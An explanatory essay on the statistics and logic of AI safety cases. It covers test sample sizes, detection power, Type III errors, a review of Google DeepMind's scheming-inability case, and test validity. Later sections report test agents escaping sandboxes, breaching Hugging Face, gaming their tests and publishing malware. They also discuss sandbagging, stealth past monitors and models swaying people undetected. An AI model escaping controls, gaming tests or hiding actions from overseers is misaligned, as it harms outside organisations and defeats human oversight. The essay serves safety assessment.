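The company's own test almost never rejects a good agent, but it would pass an agent at the limit about three times in four. With 30,000 tasks and no losses allowed, the reviewer would reject the safer agent nearly half the time. For a fixed number of tasks, a stricter rule makes false assurance less likely but false alarm more likely. The company has to run more tasks to make both errors rare.

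Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reviewer thinks it equally likely that the agent is at the limit or at twice the limit. After 3,000 clean tasks, the odds of the worse rate fall by a factor of 0.74, and its probability falls from 50% to about 43%. Kaur's formula gives the number of clean tests needed to multiply the odds by τ:

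n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Here p is the worse rate and r is the better rate divided by p. The coding-agent company would need about 23,000 clean tasks to cut the odds tenfold. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur finds that a clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, cuts the odds at least tenfold for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000, it multiplies the odds by only 0.77.

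Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of one in 100, it is 1.4 times as strong. This offers limited reassurance, because a model with that rate should have produced about five failures, so even one failure favours the safer hypothesis. With 520 prompts, a clean record outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the harm rate under the less safe hypothesis is between about 1.3 and 2.7 in 1,000.

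### Copies of the same task

All these figures assume the tasks are independent. Suppose the company's testers wrote 100 templates, such as "rename a column in this table", and produced 30 versions of each by changing the names and the files. If the agent handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than a new kind of task would.

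Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect. If each group contains m tasks, and ρ is the correlation between the results within a group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

With 30 versions per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 3,000 tasks provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. Applying the rule of three to that number gives a rough upper limit of one in 65.

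Adding more versions of each template would barely help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that the effective sample from one item cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeats, however often testers repeat the query. At a correlation of 0.5, each template is worth at most two independent tasks, so 100 templates are worth at most 200. The company could instead have written 3,000 different tasks and run each once.

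The company can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because every result in it is the same. The company would have to use something that varies, such as how often the agent attempts a command that the permission filter blocks, and hope that losses are correlated to a similar degree.

The correction has been large in other AI tests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 among them. Correcting for this reduces the effective sample to about 130 and widens the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are big. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in the judgements of language models, a correlation of 0.066 in groups of about 133 cut 8,387 observations to an effective sample of about 870.

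Repeating a prompt is still useful, because the same model can answer it safely once and unsafely the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that testing each prompt only one to three times underestimates the risk of failure, and that failures occurred even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Repeats can show how often a particular task goes wrong, but to estimate the failure rate across all tasks, the company should spend its budget on new tasks.

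### How low a rate anyone can test

A software company can run 30,000 tasks, but some industries require failure rates so low that nobody could run enough tests to verify them. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

They imagined an observer who knows nothing in advance about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For that observer:

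P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of surviving a billion hours, testers would have to run it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. An observer who starts out more optimistic needs less testing, but then most of their confidence comes from that optimism. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who expects a million hours without failure after a test of only a thousand must essentially have expected the million hours before the test began.

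Other evidence could justify a more optimistic starting assumption, but they found that each kind has limits. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its previous products, an observer with no other information should give the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, since the common ones show up first. In one command and control system, the average time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours has to start again. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough in their view.

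Buhl and colleagues' threshold for mass deaths, one in ten million per year, is much stricter than the coding agent's limit. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on the system's operating record would need 30 million years of operation without mass deaths, summed over all copies of the system, to support a claim that it meets this threshold.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their 1993 paper never set a fixed limit on the reliability people can demonstrate, though readers often credit it with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They said that what people can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence. Cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides if a result counts as a failure. If the coding-agent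 company simulated 30 million tasks with a logging program that can't detect leaks, the extra tasks would provide no evidence about leaks.

Littlewood and Strigini also objected when people used their argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a probabilistic demonstration. They preferred that society either openly accept a less strict requirement, at least early in a system's life, or not deploy the system.

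### Detection power

Some assessments look for a hidden flaw instead of counting losses. For example, testers might search for an unusual instruction that makes the coding agent delete its backups. How reassuring it is when they find nothing depends on their detection power, the probability that they find a flaw if it is there. If π is the probability of a flaw before the assessment and d is the detection power, and the testers never report a flaw that doesn't exist, Bayes' rule gives:

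P(flaw | nothing found) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose a reviewer initially puts the probability of a hidden flaw at 5%. If the testers catch half of such flaws, a clean result lowers that probability to 2.6%. If they catch 95%, it falls to 0.26%. A safety case could report "we found no hidden flaw" in both situations, although the remaining risk is ten times higher in the first. The remaining risk also depends on the initial probability. If the reviewer had started at 50%, a clean result from the weaker assessment would still leave a 33% chance of a flaw.

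The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common the flaw is. If the stronger assessment wrongly reported a flaw in 10% of sound agents, testers examining 1,000 agents would catch about 48 of the 50 flawed ones but also flag 95 of the 950 sound ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false. *The First Positive* describes an extreme version of this problem in medicine. A test for a very rare condition had produced no false positives in 13,000 cases, yet the data were consistent with anything from a 1.7% to a 100% chance that a person who tested positive had the condition.

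Testers rarely know how likely they are to detect a real flaw. Measuring how often a test errs requires cases where the right answer is already known, and real data don't supply any. For this reason, *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) used simulated data to compare statistical tests for search engines, calculating over 500 million results. For AI systems, assessors can plant flaws on purpose and count how many a separate team finds.

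Testers must also be able to tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Kaur compares red teams, groups that try to provoke harmful behaviour. One hypothetical team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. For a harm with a rate of one in 1,000, a single failure by this team is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. If a team succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence either way. Readers can't tell these two teams apart from a report that gives only the success rate against unsafe models.

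### A trial that found no significant difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind used to make viruses. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, without their safety classifiers. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

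Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time. A developer making an inability argument might be tempted to write that a randomised trial found no uplift.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but the tasks were much harder than expected. They later estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

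The other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval is more useful to a safety case than the P value. It includes both zero effect and a doubling, so a developer can't use it to claim that AI less than doubles a beginner's chance of success. A claim that AI doesn't triple the chance would have better support, at least for these tasks and these AI models. The pooled estimate is limited because the researchers chose the analysis after the fact and the result depends on their statistical model. They describe the trial as underpowered and do not claim that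 it rules out uplift.

### Testing until the agent passes

A 5% chance of false assurance applies only to a single planned test. Suppose the company runs 30,000 tasks, sees a loss, makes a change that has no effect, and starts again. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean run each time. The chance of at least one clean run is 23% in five attempts and 64% in twenty. If the company reports only its last run, readers can't tell whether the agent passed on the first attempt or a later one.

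The company can legitimately restart the count after a real repair, because the earlier failures belong to a different version of the agent. The safety case should still report how many versions failed. The company can also set the number of tasks and the passing score before testing starts, or use a sequential design, which lets it check the data several times but requires stronger evidence at each check.

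Companies can also choose which analysis of a data set to report. In the biology trial, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group, with a P value of 0.059. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger and the P value was 0.025. Only the second result is significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05, so somebody could play down the risk by quoting only the first, or raise an alarm by quoting only the second. Hong and colleagues reported both, and had registered their main outcome before the trial began.

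The usual remedy when making many comparisons is to require stronger evidence for each one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison, so users can't limit it to the ones they want to report. If the default assumption is "no hazard", though, the correction makes real harm harder to detect. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt to a user's state, models failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases when they followed the recommended policy and in 1 of 72 without it. The P value was 0.116 before correction and 0.579 after. The study rightly claims neither that the policy reduces safety nor that it has no such effect, but a careless reader could take 0.579 as evidence that the policy is harmless.

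When the default assumption is that an agent is unsafe, requiring it to pass many tests makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a reviewer accepts an agent only if it passes 20 tests for 20 different hazards, and each test has at most a 5% chance of clearing an agent that has the hazard. An agent with even one of the hazards has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20, so the reviewer doesn't need to correct for the number of tests to limit false assurance. But if a safe agent fails each test 5% of the time, independently of the others, it will fail at least one of the 20 about 64% of the time.

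### What each error costs

How much risk of each error to accept depends on how much harm each error does. If false assurance does k times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer who wants to minimize expected harm should accept the system only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/(1 + k). If a hidden flaw in the coding agent would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, the threshold is about 1%. The reviewer can then accept the agent after the assessment that catches 95% of flaws, which leaves a risk of 0.26%, but should refuse it after the one that catches half, which leaves 2.6%. If the flaw would do only 20 times as much harm, the threshold is 4.8% and either assessment is good enough.

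Many philosophers think that risk assessors should weigh the consequences of each kind of error when deciding which hypotheses to accept. MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral assessment in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*. He objects that the philosophers' argument treats risk assessment as a series of null hypothesis tests, which he considers a poor model of it. In the coding-agent example, the assessor could report a 2.6% chance of a flaw and let the people answerable for the release decide whether that is too high. But the assessor needs a rough idea of the consequences before testing starts, to know how much detection power to aim for.

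OpenAI has sometimes chosen to risk a false alarm. Its safety framework has a capability level called "High", which requires extra safeguards. The company treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Both times it described the decision as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. If the models were below it, the decisions made extra work for OpenAI and somewhat obstructed legitimate biologists and security researchers. That harm was fairly small, because a High rating still allowed the company to release the model. Waiting for proof could have been much worse, since a trial as small as the one in biology would miss a doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three.

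## Claims that miss the danger: Type III errors

Suppose the coding-agent company runs 91,500 test tasks, and the agent loses data in no more than four of them. The company's claim is true and has good evidence behind it. Six months later, criminals exploit a flaw in a login page the agent wrote and take a customer's online shop offline for a week. The claim is still true, because the agent has neither destroyed nor leaked any data, but it doesn't cover a danger that customers needed to know about.

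This is a Type III error, a sound answer to the wrong question. It is easy to overlook because the claim is true and well supported, and most reviewers of a safety case check only for that. Running more of the same tasks would have made the reviewer more confident without exposing the error.

### Rival meanings of the name

Statisticians have used the term "Type III error" for several different mistakes. Florence Nightingale David joked in 1947 that critics might accuse her of an error "of the third kind", by which she meant choosing a test to suit her sample, according to the online reference pages of EPFL, a Swiss university. A year later Frederick Mosteller gave the name to a real problem, in which someone comparing several groups correctly concludes that they are not all alike but picks the wrong one as the odd one out.

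In Henry Kaiser's similar version, from 1960, the tester rightly concludes that two things differ but gets the direction wrong. The coding-agent company would make this error if it found a real difference between two versions of its agent and released the worse one, believing it was better. Urbano and colleagues, who define the error this way, found it in up to 2% of their simulated comparisons of search engines when samples were small or when they used certain quality measures.

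*Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) uses the term differently, to mean giving "the right answer to the wrong problem". In one example, a geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by gamma rays with those caused by neutrons. About 7% of the radiation in his neutron experiment was gamma rays, so he subtracted 7% from the dose before giving his data to a statistician, but he did not subtract the mutations those gamma rays had caused. The statistician correctly tested the difference between the two sets of figures, but the result was still not a comparison of neutrons with gamma rays.

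In another example, an engineer asked how to estimate a distribution from a list of particle sizes, and a busy statistician handed him a paper on the method. The sizes were cut-off points set by the engineer's technique, not a sample, and he had measured the percentage of particles above each one. The engineer discovered the mistake only because one of his results fell far outside the range of a table in the paper.

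Kimball blamed poor communication. The researcher doesn't explain the whole problem, and the statistician doesn't ask. A safety case can go wrong in the same way if the people who run the tests never find out what the board will use the results for.

*On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) treats a similar idea as a probability, the chance that somebody has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. This probability would be useful to know, but it is hard to see how anyone could calculate it for a safety case without a list of all the problems the company might have solved instead.

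Kimball's meaning fits safety cases best. Mosteller's and Kaiser's errors are wrong answers to the question the tester asked, and a bigger sample makes them rarer, but it can't correct a wrong question. Johnson, Medlin and colleagues (2019) argue in *On scoping a test that addresses the wrong objective* that an experiment needs enough statistical power, but that matching its hypotheses to the test's objectives matters more.

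Type III errors seem to be what still causes crashes in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish verification, which checks that an aircraft meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which checks that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They say that no modern aircraft has had an accident because verification failed, and that investigators have traced all the failures to requirements validation. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control software MCAS, where the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in a single sensor. Aviation verifies its software by slow and expensive methods that depend on knowing how the software works. Nobody knows that about a large AI model, so AI developers can't assume their verification is as good, and they will probably make both kinds of error.

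### Four ways to miss the danger

A claim can miss the danger because it is vague, covers the wrong system, leaves out a hazard, or rests on a mistaken view of how the harm would happen. The coding-agent company could make any of these mistakes.

The word "destroy" is ambiguous. If the agent deletes a table of orders and the customer restores last night's copy, only today's orders are gone. The testers might not count this as a loss because a backup existed, but the customer would. The claim also counts a one-minute repair and an eight-hour database migration as one task each. Until the company settles these points, a reviewer can't tell whether the claim covers the losses that customers care about.

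The company may also have drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place. It tested the model and the permission filter, but a customer's setup will include more, such as a memory of earlier tasks, a colleague who approves changes and a program that deploys approved changes. The agent might finish its task without touching any data, and an hour later that program could apply the agent's change to the live database and wipe it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that complex systems fail when people draw the boundary around the equipment, or in AI the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service. They point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "abstraction error" to mean judging one part and applying the conclusion to the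 whole.

The insecure login page is a missing hazard. Even if the company had defined every word of its claim and tested the agent exactly as customers use it, the claim would still not have covered the quality of the code.

A false theory of harm is harder to notice. Suppose the company believes that the agent can destroy data only by running a command it has no permission to run. If that were true, a filter that blocked every such command would make the agent safe, and the company would only have to test the filter. But an agent with permission to edit a clean-up script could change it so that it empties the wrong folder when the customer's server runs it next month. The customer would lose those files even though the filter had worked perfectly.

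These faults overlap: the clean-up script, for example, does its damage outside the system that the company tested. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different repairs. The company can fix a vague word by defining it, though it may then have to recount its results. If it drew the system's boundary in the wrong place, it has to run new tests. A false theory can invalidate the whole argument, but it is also the easiest fault to refute, because one counter-example is enough, whereas nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

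### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that followed eleven months later. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, had little contact with Google DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents.

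Phuong and colleagues' top-level claim was that the model, as deployed, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. They supported this claim with a theory of harm and a set of test results.

According to the theory, a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm:

- Top human-level stealth. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those few. As the reviewers point out, this also assumes that companies will oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee people, and that AI is enough like a human employee for the comparison to hold.
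- Basic situational awareness, which involves knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using them to get things done, and seeking out more. The support for this premise was expert consensus.

According to the test results, the model lacked at least one of the two:

- It did not have top human-level stealth, because the tests reflected the stealth that real scheming would need, and the model did worse on them than humans.
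- It did not have sufficient situational awareness, because a model that fails the tests doesn't have it, and this model failed them.

If H is severe harm, S is stealth and A is awareness, the argument runs:

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The logic is valid, and it seems to leave a margin of safety because the model need only lack one of the two abilities, but that margin depends on the theory that harm requires both. The reviewers doubted this theory. A model with no awareness of its situation could find the relevant facts in its instructions, and a model with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

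The argument also rests partly on safeguards, not on inability alone, because its theory of harm relies on people watching the model. If that oversight is poor, a model could fail every test and still be dangerous.

### Undefined terms and an undefined system

Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind described it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers thought the developer must state what scale of harm its safety case covers, because society has not agreed on a threshold. To proceed, they set their own threshold at a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

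The term "internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A misbehaving model could do far more damage if it were used throughout Google. The reviewers could not find out which teams would use the model, what they would use it for, or who would oversee it.

The reviewers also had no description of the system. The "model" might have meant the language model alone, or the language model with its tools, its memory and the software that lets it act as an agent. The reviewers wrote their own description, with eleven components ranging from the person who sets the task to the procedure for responding to incidents. They thought Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. The other components might make up for what the language model lacked. The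 system could build up a good knowledge of its deployment from notes from many earlier sessions, and a chain of harmless-looking steps could get past the monitors even if the language model was not especially stealthy.

Finally, the claim was broader than the argument for it. In the text of their paper, Phuong and colleagues called the model "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, but in their diagram they wrote that it "could not" cause severe harm, without mentioning scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, because Google DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. A reader who saw only the diagram would think that the developer had also ruled out severe harm from a model that openly pursues the wrong goal.

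### Whether severe harm needs stealth

The most damaging objection concerns the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled its evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short comparison with human employees. They offered two counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more.
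- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty software into use. It sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

In each case, one bad change got past the ordinary checks, with no need for stealth, at a company where a single change could do enormous damage.

Both were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind's theory is about a model that intends harm. They still count against the premise, because if an honest mistake can get through, so can a deliberate change that looks like a mistake, and a saboteur can pick the change that will do the most damage. Companies make a vast number of updates and very few end like this, which is a reasonable argument that a saboteur would usually fail and that severe harm is unlikely. But the premise was that severe harm cannot happen. Phuong and colleagues themselves noted that an AI may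 get more opportunities to cause harm than a person does.

It is less clear whether these losses count as severe. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. CrowdStrike's was above it, but may not have "significantly harmed humanity". The premise is therefore false under one definition of severe harm and perhaps true under another, and the safety case contains no definition that settles which applies.

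The reviewers mention a third example, the French bank Société Générale, only in passing. A trader there hid his positions from his managers and cost the bank nearly €5 billion in 2008, so the case is closer to scheming than a faulty update is. But judging whether his stealth was at the top human level would also require a definition of that level.

The other premises of the theory are also weak. Google DeepMind acknowledged that developers may oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, because AI produces so much code and close oversight costs money. In the company's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being noticed. The reviewers found that one of the two main sources for the expert consensus on situational awareness also describes alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

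### How strong the test evidence was

Two of the reviewers graded the test results on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For each claim, they considered how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They published no probabilities because they thought any figures would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
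| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model does not have top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model does not have sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

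The evidence moderately supports narrow claims about how the model behaved on the tests, and weakly supports the claims about what it could do in deployment. Nine of the eleven awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative, one where the model has to cover its tracks and one where it has to get prohibited content past a monitor. The results also can't rule out sandbagging.

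Better tests would have improved these grades but not fixed the theory. Even conclusive evidence that a model lacks stealth and situational awareness would not rule out harm that requires neither. The reviewers described three ways an employee's mistake could lead to such harm: a researcher tests an agent in a badly isolated environment, an engineer lets a coding assistant change important systems without proper review, or a security team gives a bug-hunting tool too much access. Stealth and awareness would help the model in all three cases, but it would not need them. The reviewers considered all three moderately plausible unless the company took extra security measures.

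### In Google DeepMind's favour

The reviewers were trying to show that the argument was inadequate, not that severe harm would occur, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have been as harmless as Google DeepMind thought. They also praised the safety case for its clear structure and thoughtful tests, and for being more open about its weaknesses than most of what AI companies publish. Google DeepMind had already identified 10 of the 20 defeaters the reviewers listed.

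It is also unclear whether anyone relied on the safety case to make a decision. Google DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (the document that describes the model and its tests), which suggests it played some part in the release. But the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case was a research exercise, and judged it by the standards of a deployment decision.

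If Google DeepMind's argument was research, many of the complaints about it are weaker. Few people would expect a research paper to include a log of hazards or a numerical limit on risk, and Google DeepMind may have such documents that it has not published. The premise about oversight is harder to excuse, because research arguments also need true premises and other developers may use this one as a template.

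Phuong and colleagues could have avoided much of the trouble by claiming only that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Scheming requires some situational awareness almost by definition, because a model can hardly plan to deceive overseers it doesn't know about. The narrower claim would also have made it clear to readers that the company needed separate arguments for other kinds of harm.

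### Harm during testing

Google DeepMind's safety case covered a deployed model, but a model can do harm before it is deployed. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model the company never intended to release. The agents were mainly looking for ways to cheat on their test.

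A safety case for a public product would not have covered these events, because this model was never going to be a product. OpenAI was also running it with fewer safeguards than its released systems have, to find out what it could do. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI could have made a true and well-supported claim about its released systems during the break-in.

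Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. In the most serious incident, a model obtained several hundred rows of real data from a database. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic, too, reports that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened.

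Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A company that had promised fewer than one such incident in 10,000 runs would have kept its promise.

These events are also relevant to the theory that harm requires stealth and situational awareness. Anthropic's models were mostly wrong about their situation. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but decided that it was still in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, so awareness limited the harm in that run. In another incident, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on.

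OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble well before the break-in. One team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. An agent doesn't need top human-level stealth if the people who notice it don't understand what they are seeing. No reported damage from these incidents comes near $1 billion, so they don't refute Google DeepMind's theory about severe harm, but they give reason to doubt that oversight would stop every agent less skilled than an expert saboteur.

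Much of what is known about May and June comes from OpenAI. The independent investigation by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

The hazard was foreseeable. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had warned that a model can cause harm even if its developer never deploys it externally. In April, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had described how an agent could reach outside systems when a researcher tests it in an environment with a powerful account and unrestricted internet access.

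Developers run such tests partly to gather evidence for safety decisions. To find out which safeguards a model needs, they have to test it without them, and the safety case for the released product doesn't cover the hazard this creates. The same could happen at the coding-agent company. If its testers work on a copy of a customer's database but leave in a password for the original, the agent might wipe the original before the product goes on sale, and the company's claim about customers' tasks would still be true.

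The company could widen its claim to cover everything from the first training run to the last customer, but that would be very hard to support. Separate cases for training, testing, internal use and release would be more practical, as long as somebody checks for gaps between them. OpenAI's September guidelines stop at training, while a safety case for a public product usually starts at its release, so a hacking test on a finished model might not be covered by either.

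## Tests that do not measure what the claim says

A company can make the right claim and still test it badly. Suppose the coding-agent company has agreed with its customers on what counts as destroying or leaking data. Its automatic grader compares the files on the test machine before and after each task and records a loss if any are missing. If the agent copies a table of customers' addresses to a public website, every file is still in place, so the grader records the task as clean. The grader detects only deletion, but the claim also covers leaks. The test therefore lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the property named in the claim.

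Now suppose the grader catches every kind of loss, but the testers ran the agent from an account without permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing because it couldn't, so the result isn't evidence that it behaves safely. The test lacks internal validity, which requires that a result come from the cause assumed in the argument and not from a fault in the test.

Both faults can produce the same 3,000 clean tasks, but a faulty grader is much easier to repair. If the company kept full logs, it can fix the grader and regrade the old tasks. If the agent had the wrong account, the company has to rerun every task.

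Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure*, argues that AI safety tests are experiments and that people should read them as critically as any others. Her graduate school journal club asked what a paper's researchers had measured and what claims that supported. For example, a paper might report that treated cells contain less of a protein and claim that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster.

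Test faults that make a model look weaker than it is do the most damage to an inability argument, because the developer may then release a dangerous model. Faults that make a model look stronger than it is do more damage when safety depends on the model's skill, such as when a coding agent has to move a database without losing data.

### Proxies that are too narrow

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, developers use proxies (tests and observations in more limited settings). OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 check for both destructive actions and exposure of sensitive data, so they cover the leaks that the coding-agent company's grader would miss.

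A narrow test can be good evidence that a model is safe but poor evidence that it is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that tests of whether AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon arguably miss the physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of laboratory work. A model that can't answer written questions about the work probably won't help an amateur much, but even one that answers them all may not help enough, because the amateur still has to do the work by hand. High scores could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. Epoch AI concluded that they were not strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to build such weapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards, since the results made the risk plausible.

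Developers often use the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines, as a proxy for safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a refusal test but fail people who need support or directions to human help. Anthropic counts declining to engage with a user in crisis as a failure, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In biology and cybersecurity, the company wants a model to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would enable harm. It recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

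A model can get a good score by not answering. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes running BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias, on the company's own models. Some scored zero, which means no bias, and the researchers were pleased until a colleague suggested a check, which showed that the models weren't answering the questions at all. Similarly, a coding agent that declined every task would never lose any data, so a grader that checks for data loss also has to check that the agent did the work.

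Refusals are poor evidence for an inability argument. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and a user may find a wording that gets past the refusal.

Single-message tests miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes an example from Anthropic's recommendations in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

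### How often designers check their own tests

Psychologists developed construct validity for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied it to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and narrowed them down using keywords and a small language model. Then 29 experts read 445 papers that each introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They recorded what the designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they claimed about the results.

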